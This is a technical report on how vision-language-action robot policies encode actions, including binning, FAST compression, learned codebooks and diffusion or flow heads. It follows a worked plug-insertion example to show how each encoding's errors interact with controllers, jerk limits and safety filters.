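# How the encoding of robot actions affects safety: binning, FAST compression and diffusion action heads

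## From a model's output to a moving arm, and where safety limits sit

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which already connects pictures with text, and train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. Given the instruction "put the sponge in the basket" and the current camera views, the trained model outputs numbers that set where the arm goes next.

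Language models produce tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but motors need real-valued commands. Some VLA designers therefore represent motion as tokens. Binning divides the range of each coordinate into equal intervals and gives each interval a token, FAST compresses a stretch of motion before converting it to tokens, and learned codebooks use a trained network to choose the codes. Other designers attach a continuous action head, usually a diffusion or flow-matching module, which generates real numbers without tokens.

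When a model picks actions from a finite vocabulary, the movement the robot needs may be missing, or the chosen sequence may be jerky or fail to decode into any movement. A robot arm can hurt someone, but whether these failures are dangerous depends heavily on the software between the network and the motors, which reworks every number before the arm moves.

### One command, from camera to motor

For example, a robot arm might push a plug towards a socket along a single axis. It receives commands at a control rate of 10 Hz, or ten times a second, and each command is a displacement in millimetres for the next tenth of a second. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the tokenizer of that name, lists robot datasets with control rates from 5 Hz for simple pick-and-place to 50 Hz for two-armed shirt folding. One of its insertion datasets runs at 10 Hz, so the control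 rate in this example is realistic.

From a single set of images, the VLA predicts ten of these commands, enough for one second of motion. This sequence is called an action chunk. Chunks make it easier to produce coherent motion, but the robot then acts on outdated images. The policy that Pertsch and colleagues trained on the DROID dataset predicted 15 steps, or one second of motion, and the robot executed 8 or all 15 of them before the policy received new images. Executing fewer steps per chunk makes the robot more responsive, but according to *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026), it also requires more computation and creates more transitions between chunks that the model generated independently.

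Computation time differs between encodings. Pertsch and colleagues report that, on an NVIDIA 4090 graphics card, the diffusion version of their model π0 takes about 100 ms to generate a one-second chunk, while the FAST version takes about 750 ms. For an arm that receives commands at 10 Hz, those delays last about 1 and 7.5 command periods. While the model computes, the arm can either wait or keep executing the old chunk. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) identifies worse jumps between chunks as a drawback of continuing with the old one.

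The numbers inside the network are not millimetres, either. Pertsch and colleagues use quantile normalization, which rescales each action dimension so that its 1st and 99th percentiles in the training data become -1 and 1. Suppose that in the plug robot's training data those percentiles are -20 mm and +30 mm. A displacement *a* then becomes

*x* = 2(*a* + 20)/50 − 1 = (*a* − 5)/25,

so standing still is -0.2, not 0, and a 12 mm advance is 0.28. The reason for using percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum is that large robot datasets contain a few wild actions, which would otherwise stretch the whole scale. About 2% of the training displacements fall outside the range by construction. A 40 mm move, for example, maps to 1.4, and some pipelines clip it back to 1.

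Before execution the software inverts the formula: *a* = 5 + 25*x*. Any error in the network's output therefore grows by a factor of 25 mm per unit, and an error of 0.01 becomes a quarter of a millimetre. (If somebody loads the percentiles of a different robot, every command comes out at the wrong scale. That mistake is equally available to tokens and to continuous heads.)

The output is still only one target every 100 ms, while the joint controller typically runs at 1 kHz, so it has to fill a hundred cycles between targets. It may interpolate, or it may pull the arm towards the latest target as a spring would. *CRISP* (San José Pro, Hausdörfer and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source controller of the spring type, built for learned policies because these often produce low-frequency or discontinuous commands. The controller can smooth the targets with an exponential filter and clip the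 distance between target and arm so that a faraway target does not produce a huge pull.

The controller adds errors of its own. When San José Pro and colleagues gave a real Franka arm a sudden new target, it settled 4.73 mm away from it with the plain spring controller and 0.81 mm away with clipping switched on. The figures depend on the tuning, but both are much larger than the tenth of a millimetre that might be lost to rounding.

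### Displacement from where?

A command also needs a reference point, and the choice of reference point determines what happens to small errors. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three conventions. Suppose the plug is 100 mm from the robot's base and should move to 110, 120 and then 130 mm. Absolute commands give positions in the robot's fixed frame (110, 120, 130). Relative commands measure every target from the plug's position when the model makes its prediction (10, 20, 30). Delta commands give the increment for each step (10, 10, 10).

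If the second number is 2 mm too large, absolute or relative commands send the arm to 122 and then to 130, so the error is gone by the next step. Delta commands send it to 122 and then to 132, and it stays 2 mm off for the rest of the chunk. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that a lag or a slip also shifts all the later targets if the software applies each delta to the arm's actual position.

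*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much prediction errors can grow when deltas are summed. If the errors in a chunk of *k* steps have total size δ (the Euclidean norm of the error vector), summing deltas can enlarge them to about (2*k* + 1)δ/π, or 6.7δ for ten steps, whereas relative and absolute commands leave them at δ. Consistent with this bound, relative commands beat deltas by more than 10% on average across three real-robot tasks.

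Absolute commands are immune to drift, but relative commands also beat them in the same experiments, for instance by 89.6 to 69.0 in average progress score for one regression policy on a single-arm robot. Yi and colleagues also found absolute commands worst for all four action heads they compared on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. Deltas and relative commands scored within about 2.5 points of each other there, a much smaller gap than Feng and colleagues measured. One group defines deltas from the pose the arm has reached and the other from the previous predicted target, which might explain some of the difference.

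The plug robot uses deltas. Within a chunk, each displacement starts from the previous target, and each new chunk starts from the measured position. Small errors can therefore add up within a chunk, which makes this robot a good place to look for errors caused by the encoding.

### Limits that change a command or stop it

A hard limit is a bound on position, speed, acceleration, jerk or force that something other than the learned model enforces. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and it is high when a motion starts, stops or turns abruptly. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives the bounds for the FR3, a common research arm. In translation, the hand may not exceed a speed of 3.0 m/s, an acceleration of 9.0 m/s² or a jerk of 4,500 m/s³. A command that exceeds any of these bounds aborts the motion immediately.

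The plug robot stays far below the speed limit. Its 99th-percentile command, 30 mm in a tenth of a second, is 0.3 m/s. Its jerk depends almost entirely on how the software interpolates between targets. According to Franka's manual for its control library, the robot computes speed, acceleration and jerk by repeatedly subtracting successive commands that are 1 ms apart. Suppose the software joins the plug robot's targets with straight lines, and two successive displacements are 10 mm and 10.5 mm. The speed then changes by 5 mm/s within 1 ms. That is an acceleration of 5 m/s² and a jerk of 5,000 m/s³, which is enough jerk to make the arm stop.

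A policy that commands +30, -20 and +30 mm in a row would shake the arm violently. Yet averaged over the 100 ms steps, the acceleration is 5 m/s² and the jerk is only 100 m/s³, about 2% of the jerk the manufacturer permits. An interpolator that spreads the changes out could keep this shake within the same limits that a crude one exceeds at half a millimetre. The limits protect the machine from commands it cannot follow, but they do not check whether the motion makes sense.

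The control library also offers a rate limiter, which alters commands to fit the limits instead of stopping the arm, though Franka warns that applying it to a discontinuous signal can make the arm unstable. The limits also depend on the type of command. A spring-type controller such as CRISP sends torques instead of positions, and for torque commands the condition that Franka Robotics lists is a bound on how fast the torque may change. The arm also stops when the estimated external force passes a threshold that the user sets. According to the manual, these force checks "do not guarantee any safety to the user".

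A safety filter can account for the robot's surroundings, which none of these limits do. It is a module that changes a proposed action as little as possible to satisfy a stated constraint. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete example. A VLA proposes hand displacements at 15 Hz, a depth camera locates an obstacle, and the software encloses the obstacle and the hand in separate ellipsoids. Before each action goes to the 1 kHz controller, the filter solves a small optimization problem, built on a control barrier function, to find the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the ellipsoids apart.

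Note where the filter sits. It receives a decoded displacement and cannot tell whether a token or a continuous head produced it.

### Missing the socket and breaking it

If the plug misses the socket, the robot has failed at its task. A safety failure is a collision, a force greater than an object or a person can withstand, or an unintended motion. Unintended motion counts even when the arm hits nothing, because people nearby rely on the arm going roughly where they expect.

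Robotics papers mostly report task success, which is a poor measure of safety. Huang and colleagues measured task success and collisions separately for two tasks and two VLAs, with 20 trials per combination and an obstacle in the robot's direct path in every trial. Without a filter, the policies collided in every trial but still finished the task in 30% to 70% of them. With the filter, the same policies never collided but finished only 5% to 40%, because the corrections pushed the arm into situations that its training data hardly covered. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would therefore have ranked the unfiltered policies higher. Training on more varied demonstrations raised success to between 65% and 90%, still without collisions.

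In free space, the danger of a miss depends on clearance, so a 2 mm error matters once something fragile is less than 2 mm from the intended path. On contact, it depends on how hard the controller keeps pushing. For example, a plug might land on the faceplate beside the socket while the policy keeps commanding 5 mm per step. If the controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, a value used in an example in Franka's manual, then after one step the target is 5 mm behind the plate and the arm presses with 10 N. If each step is added to the previous target, after ten steps the target is 50 mm behind the plate and the force is 100 N, unless the controller clips the error or a force threshold stops the arm. If the software instead measured each step from the position the arm had actually reached, the force would stay at 10 N, even with the same encoding and the same initial miss.

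### The claim in four premises

This report examines the claim that discrete encodings endanger people and objects in ways that continuous heads do not, and that the safety limits outside the model deal with this danger. The claim has four premises, which the following sections test in order.

1. **Discrete encoding adds errors that continuous heads lack.** Rounding plainly does, in the narrow sense. But continuous heads are not clean either. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) shows noticeable jitter from OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with real-valued outputs, after training directly on high-frequency actions. And Yi and colleagues, who describe the field's consensus that continuous outputs are lossless and therefore more precise, found that plain uniform bins matched or beat them in task success.

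2. **The errors reach the actuators.** Filters and springs may swallow an error before it becomes motion, and the next chunk may correct it. With delta commands it may also grow on the way.

3. **The errors are large enough to break a safety constraint.** This depends on clearance and stiffness as much as on the encoding, and a lower success rate does not establish it.

4. **A limit outside the model catches them.** This is the reassuring premise, and it needs as much evidence as the alarming ones. A limit can only catch an error that shows up in the quantity it bounds, and the shake at 2% of the permitted jerk is an early sign that some errors will not.

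## How binning, FAST and learned codebooks encode an action

Every discrete encoding rounds something. Binning rounds each displacement, FAST rounds the frequencies that make up a stretch of motion, and a learned codebook rounds the output of a neural network. To see the difference, take one chunk for the plug robot. The plug is 70 mm from the socket, approaches quickly and slows down before contact, so the ten displacements are

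12, 12, 12, 11, 9, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1 mm.

After quantile normalization, *x* = (*a* − 5)/25, they become

0.28, 0.28, 0.28, 0.24, 0.16, 0.04, −0.04, −0.12, −0.16, −0.16.

### Binning

*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented a robot policy whose outputs are all binned values. According to *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), the policy has eleven outputs with 256 bins each: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the mobile base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and ending the episode.

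Its successor, RT-2, starts from a pretrained vision-language model. Such a model can already write text, and the RT-2 variant based on PaLI-X uses this ability to write actions as bin numbers. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), which pooled robot datasets and trained both RT-1 and RT-2 on them, gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". The variant based on PaLM-E instead reuses the 256 rarest tokens in the vocabulary to represent actions, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025).

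OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, also reuses rare tokens. The tokenizer of its language model, Llama 2, reserves only 100 tokens for additions, so the developers overwrote the 256 least-used tokens, as *OpenVLA* (2024) explains. Both routes leave the model's architecture unchanged. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robot data and web data can then share the same training loss.

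RT-2's bins run from the smallest to the largest value in the data, while OpenVLA's run from the 1st to the 99th percentile. Suppose the most extreme displacements in the plug robot's data were −100 and +155 mm. Bins covering that range would be about 1 mm wide, whereas bins between the percentiles, −20 and +30 mm, are about 0.2 mm wide.

The documentation of PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, which reproduces OpenVLA's scheme, gives the exact mapping. There are 256 evenly spaced edges from −1 to 1, which makes 255 intervals, so the usual phrase "256 bins" is off by one. A normalized value *x* below 1 falls into interval

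*d* = ⌊127.5(*x* + 1)⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the decoder returns the centre of that interval,

*x̂* = −1 + (2*d* − 1)/255.

For the plug robot an interval is 50/255 = 0.196 mm wide, so the rounding error inside the range is at most 0.098 mm. A 12 mm step falls into interval 164. OpenVLA would write it as token 31,836 of Llama's 32,000, and it decodes to 12.06 mm. The whole chunk becomes

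164, 164, 164, 159, 148, 133, 123, 113, 108, 108,

and the decoded displacements add up to 70.4 mm instead of 70.

Each token has its own bin centre, so any sequence of the right length decodes to some motion. However, the sequences can be long. A chunk with *H* time steps and *D* action dimensions takes *H* × *D* tokens, which is ten for the plug robot but 700 for one second of two-armed shirt folding at 50 Hz with 14 dimensions.

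### Why binned chunks train poorly at high control rates

Sequences of hundreds of tokens are slow to generate, but Pertsch and colleagues identify a worse problem, which arises in training. A VLA that outputs tokens is usually autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the observation *o* and all the tokens before it. Training minimizes

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*Tᵢ* | *T*₁, …, *Tᵢ*₋₁, *o*).

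During training, the earlier tokens come from the demonstration, so they are always correct. If a token nearly always equals the one from the previous time step, the model can reach a low loss by copying that earlier token and barely using the images.

Neighbouring tokens match more often at higher control rates. In the plug robot's chunk, the largest change between neighbours is 15 intervals, from 148 to 133. If the same motion is sampled at 100 Hz, each displacement is a tenth as large, but so are the percentiles that normalize it. The normalized curve therefore keeps its shape but has ten times as many points, and the largest change between neighbours drops to one or two intervals. At 1 kHz, most tokens would repeat the previous one. As Pertsch and colleagues describe it, the information that a token adds to its predecessors approaches zero as the control rate rises, and the learning signal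 shrinks with it.

The FAST paper uses an artificial task to show how binning fails at high sampling rates. A small autoregressive transformer received four random points and had to predict the smooth curve, a cubic spline, that passes through them. The researchers binned the curve's values into 256 levels and varied only the number of samples per curve, from 25 to 800. The predictions were good with few samples, but the error rose steeply as the number grew, until the model just repeated the first value for the whole curve. The curves were no harder at 800 samples than at 25, so the encoding must be responsible. When the researchers encoded the same curves with the frequency transform that FAST uses, the error stayed low at every sampling rate.

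If the plug robot's policy failed in this way, it would repeat token 164 ten times. The plug would travel 120.6 mm instead of 70 mm and reach the socket at full approach speed. Neither the decoder nor a jerk limit would flag the failure before contact, because every token is valid and the speed never changes.

On real robots, policies with binned chunks made no progress at table clearing at 20 Hz or shirt folding at 50 Hz, which fits the explanation. Pertsch and colleagues also cite OpenVLA, which learned well from low-frequency datasets but struggled with DROID at 15 Hz. The explanation fits that case less well because, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), OpenVLA receives a single image and outputs a single action, so its output has no earlier time step to copy. Something else, such as the variety of scenes in DROID, may have caused the trouble.

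The copying problem also affects only the model's outputs. Pertsch and colleagues still bin the arm's measured state into 256 levels, because the model takes that state as input and never has to predict it.

### FAST

FAST addresses the copying problem by compressing each chunk before turning it into tokens, so that each token carries more information. It mainly relies on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is also the basis of JPEG image compression. The DCT rewrites a sequence as a sum of cosine waves, from a constant up to the fastest oscillation that the sampling allows. Robot motion is mostly smooth, so a few slow waves describe most of it.

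The encoder first applies quantile normalization and then transforms each action dimension separately. For a chunk of *N* steps, numbered from 0, the coefficients are

*Cₖ* = *sₖ* Σₙ *xₙ* cos(π(2*n* + 1)*k* / 2*N*),

with *s*₀ = √(1/*N*) and *sₖ* = √(2/*N*) for all other *k*. The coefficient *C*₀ measures the average of the chunk, *C*₁ measures how far it falls from start to end, and higher coefficients describe faster variation.

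Next, the encoder multiplies every coefficient by a scale γ, which is 10 by default, and rounds to the nearest integer: *qₖ* = round(γ*Cₖ*). All of FAST's information loss within the normal range happens here. For the plug robot, the scaled coefficients are

2.5, 5.6, −0.6, −0.7, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.0, 0.1,

which round to

3, 6, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

A larger scale would preserve more detail but produce more nonzero integers and more distinct values. The distinct values must all fit in the tokenizer's 1,024-entry vocabulary, and the published code, *processing action tokenizer*, will not train a tokenizer if they don't. The code also clips any coefficient below the lowest in the tokenizer's training data.

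A real arm has several action dimensions, each with its own row of integers. The encoder interleaves these rows, listing the *C*₀ values of all dimensions, then all the *C*₁ values, and so on. Pertsch and colleagues chose this order over finishing one dimension before starting the next because the robot moved more stably when the model predicted the overall shape of the motion before the details.

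The last step is byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that language models use for text. It repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training data with a new symbol, until the vocabulary is full. Long runs of zeros are common in FAST's integer sequences, so they quickly get their own tokens. If the vocabulary had one token for "−1, −1" and one for six zeros, the plug robot's chunk would shrink to four tokens: 3, 6, (−1, −1) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). BPE loses no information. Without it, the model has to generate hundreds of tokens for a complex chunk, many of them zeros, and the resulting policies perform worse, though still better than policies that use binning.

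Decoding runs the same steps backwards. The BPE tokens expand into integers, the decoder arranges them by frequency and dimension and divides them by γ, and the inverse transform gives

*x̂ₙ* = Σₖ *sₖ* (*qₖ*/γ) cos(π(2*n* + 1)*k* / 2*N*).

This only works if the tokens expand into exactly *N* integers per dimension, which an autoregressive model does not guarantee.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
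|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (mm) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| After binning (mm) | 12.06 | 12.06 | 12.06 | 11.08 | 8.92 | 5.98 | 4.02 | 2.06 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 70.4 |
| After FAST (mm) | 11.94 | 12.52 | 12.91 | 12.18 | 9.99 | 6.88 | 3.88 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 73.7 |

FAST's motion is smooth and has the right shape, but it is off by up to 1.2 mm in a single step and travels 3.7 mm too far. Nearly all of the excess comes from rounding the first coefficient, *C*₀, from 2.53 up to 3, which raises every displacement by 0.37 mm. Rounding *C*₀ can shift each step of this chunk by up to 0.4 mm, about four times the worst rounding error of a bin. With 50 steps instead of ten, the same rounding would shift each step by less than 0.2 mm, because *s*₀ shrinks as the chunk gets longer.

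FAST seems to shorten its sequences partly by giving up precision. Pertsch and colleagues describe the errors of binning and FAST at their default settings as comparable, but the plug example suggests that binning is more precise, at least for short chunks. In *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found binning nearly lossless when they measured reconstruction error.

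The savings are large when the control rate is high. These are the average token counts that Pertsch and colleagues report for one-second chunks:

| Dataset | Action dimensions | Control rate | Binning | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 (pick-and-place) | 7 | 5 Hz | 35 | 20 |
| DROID (varied tabletop tasks) | 7 | 15 Hz | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 Hz | 140 | 28 |
| Shirt folding, two arms | 14 | 50 Hz | 700 | 53 |

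FAST needs roughly 30 tokens per arm at any rate from 15 to 50 Hz, which makes sense if the count depends on the complexity of the motion and not the number of samples. More complex motion does take more tokens. In *FASTer*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed 150 to 200 FAST tokens for two seconds of whole-body motion.

Only the BPE vocabulary in FAST has to be learned from data. Pertsch and colleagues released a general version, FAST+, whose vocabulary was learned from about a million one-second action chunks from many kinds of robot. FAST+ at least halved the number of tokens on robot datasets outside its training data.

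### Learned codebooks

Unlike binning and FAST, which apply fixed formulas, a learned codebook depends on two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder condenses a chunk into a short vector *z*, a quantizer replaces *z* with one of a finite number of codes, and the decoder reconstructs the chunk from that code. The VLA learns to predict the code's index.

In vector quantization, the simplest version, the quantizer holds a list of code vectors *e*₁, *e*₂, … and picks the nearest one:

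*k* = argminⱼ ‖*z* − *eⱼ*‖².

A single list would have to be enormous to represent every motion precisely, so residual vector quantization uses several short lists in turn. The first code approximates *z*, each later code approximates the error left by the codes before it, and the decoder receives the sum.

A trained encoder's vectors have no simple meaning, so this example uses two DCT coefficients instead. For the plug robot's chunk, let *z* = (*C*₀, *C*₁) = (0.25, 0.56). Suppose the nearest code in the first list is (0.5, 0.5). The remaining error is (−0.25, 0.06), and the nearest code in the second list might be (−0.2, 0). The two codes add up to (0.3, 0.5). If the decoder is the inverse DCT, the first code alone gives a motion of 89.5 mm, and both codes together give 73.7 mm. A third list could correct most of the remaining error.

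Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *VQ-VLA*, replaced OpenVLA's bins with residual codes of this kind. They trained the encoder, decoder and code lists together by minimizing

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(‖sg(*z*) − *q*(*z*)‖² + ‖*z* − sg(*q*(*z*))‖²),

where *q*(*z*) is the sum of the chosen codes and λ is 4. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The operator sg ("stop-gradient") treats its argument as a constant, so the second term pulls the codes towards the encoder's outputs and the third pulls the encoder's outputs towards the codes. The tokenizer trains on actions alone, without images. The researchers then froze it and trained the VLA to predict its codes, with a separate range of 256 tokens for each list.

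A learned tokenizer depends heavily on its training data. Wang and colleagues first trained one on 30,000 action sequences from a single simulator, then added 10,000 from a second simulator. The VLA's success rate on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-90, which neither dataset included, rose from 14% to 81%. Binning defines a bin centre even for a displacement nobody has demonstrated, whereas a learned decoder is trained only on the motions in its data and has no formula for decoding others.

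FASTer also uses residual codes. Its encoder first splits each action into groups of related quantities, such as hand position, hand orientation and gripper state, because values are distributed very differently from one group to another. Its training loss compares the reconstruction with the original both step by step and after a DCT, so the decoder has to match the overall trend as well as the individual commands. FASTer fixes the number of tokens in advance, and Liu and colleagues report that VLAs learned fixed-length codes much more easily than variable-length ones such as FAST's.

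Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) replaces the learned list with a fixed grid. It rounds each component of *z* to one of a few fixed levels, and the combination of levels is the token. With 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels for four components, there are 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 possible tokens. This is binning applied to the encoder's output, and the encoder and decoder learn to use the grid well.

Published results differ on how precise learned codes can be. When Pertsch and colleagues compared FAST with an FSQ tokenizer, the learned codes were more efficient for rough reconstructions, but FAST improved much more with more tokens. Liu and colleagues report near-lossless reconstruction from FASTer even at high compression. Both results could be right, because the two learned quantizers differ and were trained on different data.

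### OAT and its three requirements

Liu, Han and colleagues argue in *OAT* that an action encoding for an autoregressive policy must be more than short and precise, and they set out three requirements. The first is high compression, so that the model has few tokens to predict. The second is total decodability, which means that the decoder must return a valid chunk for every possible token sequence, because the policy may generate any of them. The third is ordering, which means that early tokens should describe the overall motion and later ones should refine it.

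| Encoding | High compression | Every sequence decodes | Ordered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | no | yes | no |
| FAST | yes | no | yes |
| Earlier learned codebooks | yes | yes | no |
| OAT | yes | yes | yes |

These verdicts come from OAT, and the third row is debatable. QueST, the learned tokenizer OAT tested, has no built-in order among its tokens. Residual codes do, because each list corrects the error left by the previous lists, and FASTer calls them coarse-to-fine for this reason. But a decoder trained only on complete sums may not produce a sensible action from the first code alone.

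OAT (Ordered Action Tokenization) trains its decoder on incomplete sequences. Its transformer encoder reads a chunk of 32 steps together with eight extra vectors called registers. Each register takes in information from the chunk and from the registers before it, and the encoder keeps only the registers. FSQ with the 1,000 combinations above then turns each register into one token. The eight tokens hold about 80 bits, while binning the same chunk for an arm with seven action dimensions takes 224 tokens, or about 1,790 bits.

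The ordering comes mainly from nested dropout. For each training example, the software picks a number *K*, keeps the first *K* tokens and replaces the rest with a learned placeholder. The decoder must still reconstruct all 32 steps. The first token is always present, so the encoder learns to put the most useful information there.

In their 2026 follow-up, Liu and colleagues express this pressure as a formula. Let ε(*K*) be the expected reconstruction error with *K* tokens, and let Δᵢ be the amount by which token *i* reduces it. The average error over all choices of *K* is then

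E[ε(*K*)] = ε(0) − Σᵢ P(*K* ≥ *i*) Δᵢ.

If training picks *K* from 1, 2, 4 and 8 with equal probability, an improvement from the first token counts fully, one from the second counts three quarters, and one from the eighth counts a quarter. Reducing the error in the early tokens therefore lowers the average training loss most.

In one example chunk from the original OAT paper, the mean squared error falls from 0.592 with one token to 0.446 with two, 0.038 with four and 0.009 with eight. Policies did worse on all four simulated benchmarks when the researchers switched off nested dropout. A policy can also save computation by stopping after any number of tokens and decoding what it has. For sequences of 16 tokens, the follow-up saves more computation by generating tokens in groups of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the model runs five times instead of 16.

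In the plug robot example, stopping early might make the robot reach the socket too fast. OAT's tokens depend on its training, so this example uses FAST's integers 3, 6, −1, −1 as a handmade ordered code, with zeros in place of missing values. The first integer alone decodes to ten equal steps of 7.4 mm. The first two give a motion that slows from 14.0 to 0.7 mm per step, and all four give the FAST row in the table above. All three versions travel 73.7 mm, but the one-integer version reaches the socket at 74 mm/s, compared with 10 mm/s in the demonstration. A trained OAT would probably do better with one token, because it can use that token for the most common shape of motion instead of the average speed, but a prefix that decodes to a valid chunk may still leave out the detail that made the motion gentle.

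Liu and colleagues deliberately left precision out of the three requirements, although FASTer includes it in its own list. In their experiments, binning and FAST reconstructed actions accurately but still produced weak policies. Enlarging OAT's vocabulary from 1,000 to 4,375 tokens also made the policy worse, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting tokens from a larger vocabulary. Leaving precision out may well be right for task success, but near a fragile object a precise decoder matters even if it doesn't make the robot succeed more often.

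Total decodability also doesn't guarantee safe motion. Eight tokens with 1,000 values each allow 10²⁴ sequences, and the training data can cover only a tiny fraction of them. OAT's decoder still turns each of the others into 32 steps of motion in the correct format, but nothing in its training determines whether that motion is safe.

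## How diffusion and flow heads produce actions, and how they fail

The simplest continuous action head uses regression. The network outputs one chunk of actions, and training penalizes the squared distance between that chunk and the demonstrated one. This approach fails when demonstrators solve the same task in different ways.

Suppose the plug robot can also move sideways, and a post 50 mm wide stands between the plug and the socket. Half of the demonstrators passed 50 mm to the left of the post's centre and half passed 50 mm to the right. Call these sideways positions −1 and +1. A regression network that outputs *y* then has an expected squared error of

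½(*y* + 1)² + ½(*y* − 1)² = *y*² + 1,

which is smallest at *y* = 0. The trained robot would drive straight into the post, which no demonstrator ever did. Switching to absolute error doesn't solve the problem, because every *y* from −1 to 1 then has the same loss. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) names this averaging as a cause of unsafe behaviour in robots that learn by plain imitation. Diffusion and flow-matching heads avoid it by learning to draw samples from the range of demonstrated actions, rather than a single best guess.

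### From noise to an action chunk

Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into an action chunk. For each training example, the software takes a demonstrated chunk *A*, draws Gaussian noise ε of the same shape, picks a number τ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

*A*^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τ*A*.

The network *v* receives the blend, τ and the observation *o*, and learns the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. In the notation used here, the loss in *ScaleVLA* (2026) is

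*L* = E‖*v*(*A*^τ, τ, *o*) − (*A* − ε)‖².

(Some papers print the target as ε − *A*, which would require a minus sign in the next formula.) To generate a chunk, the software draws fresh noise and applies the following update *n* times, with τ rising from 0 to 1:

*A*^(τ+1/*n*) = *A*^τ + (1/*n*) *v*(*A*^τ, τ, *o*).

ScaleVLA takes four such steps. Its large vision-language backbone runs once per chunk, and only the smaller action head, often called an action expert, runs at every step.

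The loss is still a squared error, so it may seem surprising that the result isn't an average again. The network does learn an average, but one that depends on where the half-finished sample already is. In the post example, the velocity that minimizes the loss is

*v*(*x*, τ) = (tanh(τ*x*/(1 − τ)²) − *x*)/(1 − τ),

where the tanh term is the average of the demonstrated actions, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the blend *x*. At τ = 0 this term is zero, because pure noise says nothing about the side. As τ grows, it approaches −1 or +1. A sample that starts at 0.5 moves through 0.375, 0.305 and 0.425 and ends at 1.00 after four steps, while a sample that starts at −0.5 ends at −1.00. The initial noise therefore decides the side.

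Diffusion is a close relative. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, trained a network ε_θ to predict the noise εᵏ that the software had added to a demonstrated chunk *A*⁰:

*L* = ‖εᵏ − ε_θ(*o*, *A*⁰ + εᵏ, *k*)‖².

Generation removes the predicted noise a little at a time, as *k* counts down to zero:

*A*^(*k*−1) = α(*A*ᵏ − γ ε_θ(*o*, *A*ᵏ, *k*) + 𝒩(0, σ²*I*)).

The constants α, γ and σ depend on *k*. The last term adds a little new noise at every step, whereas flow matching is random only at the start. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used a faster sampler on real robots, which took 10 to 16 steps. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block that it could approach from either side. In simulation, the policy went left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each run. On a real arm, it succeeded in 95% of 20 trials, compared with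 20% and 0% for two older methods.

### Samples between the modes

The action distribution has two modes, one for each way around the post, but sampling can still produce an action between them. A sample that starts at exactly zero never moves, because the velocity there is zero at every τ, and samples that start close to zero can end close to zero. The plug hits the post if the final value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Even with the ideal velocity, the plug hits the post in 4% of draws with four steps, 1.3% with five and 0.01% with ten.

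These figures overstate the danger for a whole chunk. If ten time steps share the same sideways position, the two paths lie √10 times further apart in the space of chunks, and the figure for four sampling steps drops to about 0.07%. But a trained network only approximates the sharp divide between left and right, which probably makes samples in the middle more common. Chi and colleagues show example runs that commit to one side, but they do not count the samples that land between modes. A count at four or five sampling steps would be useful, because developers cut the number of steps to save time.

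### Outputs without a bound

Binning keeps every command to the plug robot between −20 and +30 mm, but a flow head has no such bound. An ideal flow head's last step returns an average of demonstrated actions, which stays within the demonstrated range. A trained network can leave that range in an unfamiliar scene. For example, a normalized output of 3 would command a movement of 5 + 25 × 3 = 80 mm in a tenth of a second.

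Some samplers limit the range of actions a head can produce, as binning does. Chi and colleagues clip their diffusion sampler's prediction to the range from −1 to 1 at every iteration, for numerical stability. They scale each action dimension by its minimum and maximum, because some demonstrated actions would otherwise be out of reach. They also capped the speed of one arm's hand at 0.43 m/s in the controller, outside the learned model.

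But not every tokenizer bounds actions the way binning does. A FAST policy could, for example, predict the integers 32 and 20 for the first two frequencies of the plug robot's chunk and zeros for the rest. Either integer can appear in an ordinary chunk, but together they decode to a first step of 52 mm, well beyond the normal range. The range of a learned codebook depends on the design of the decoder's last layer.

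### Randomness between calls

A flow head can return two different action chunks for the same images, so an engineer who wants to reproduce a collision needs the random seed as well as the camera images. Starting from zero noise every time makes flow matching repeatable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SHAPE* that it also reduced the average error between predicted and recorded wrist positions from 14.7 mm to 12.4 mm.

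Starting from zero noise lowers the average error, but in the post example it is the one starting point that leads straight into the middle, between the two demonstrated paths. The lower error could partly come from the same averaging that makes regression dangerous, since a path between two demonstrated ones is never very far from either. Average distance from the recordings can't distinguish a better prediction from a compromise between two good ones.

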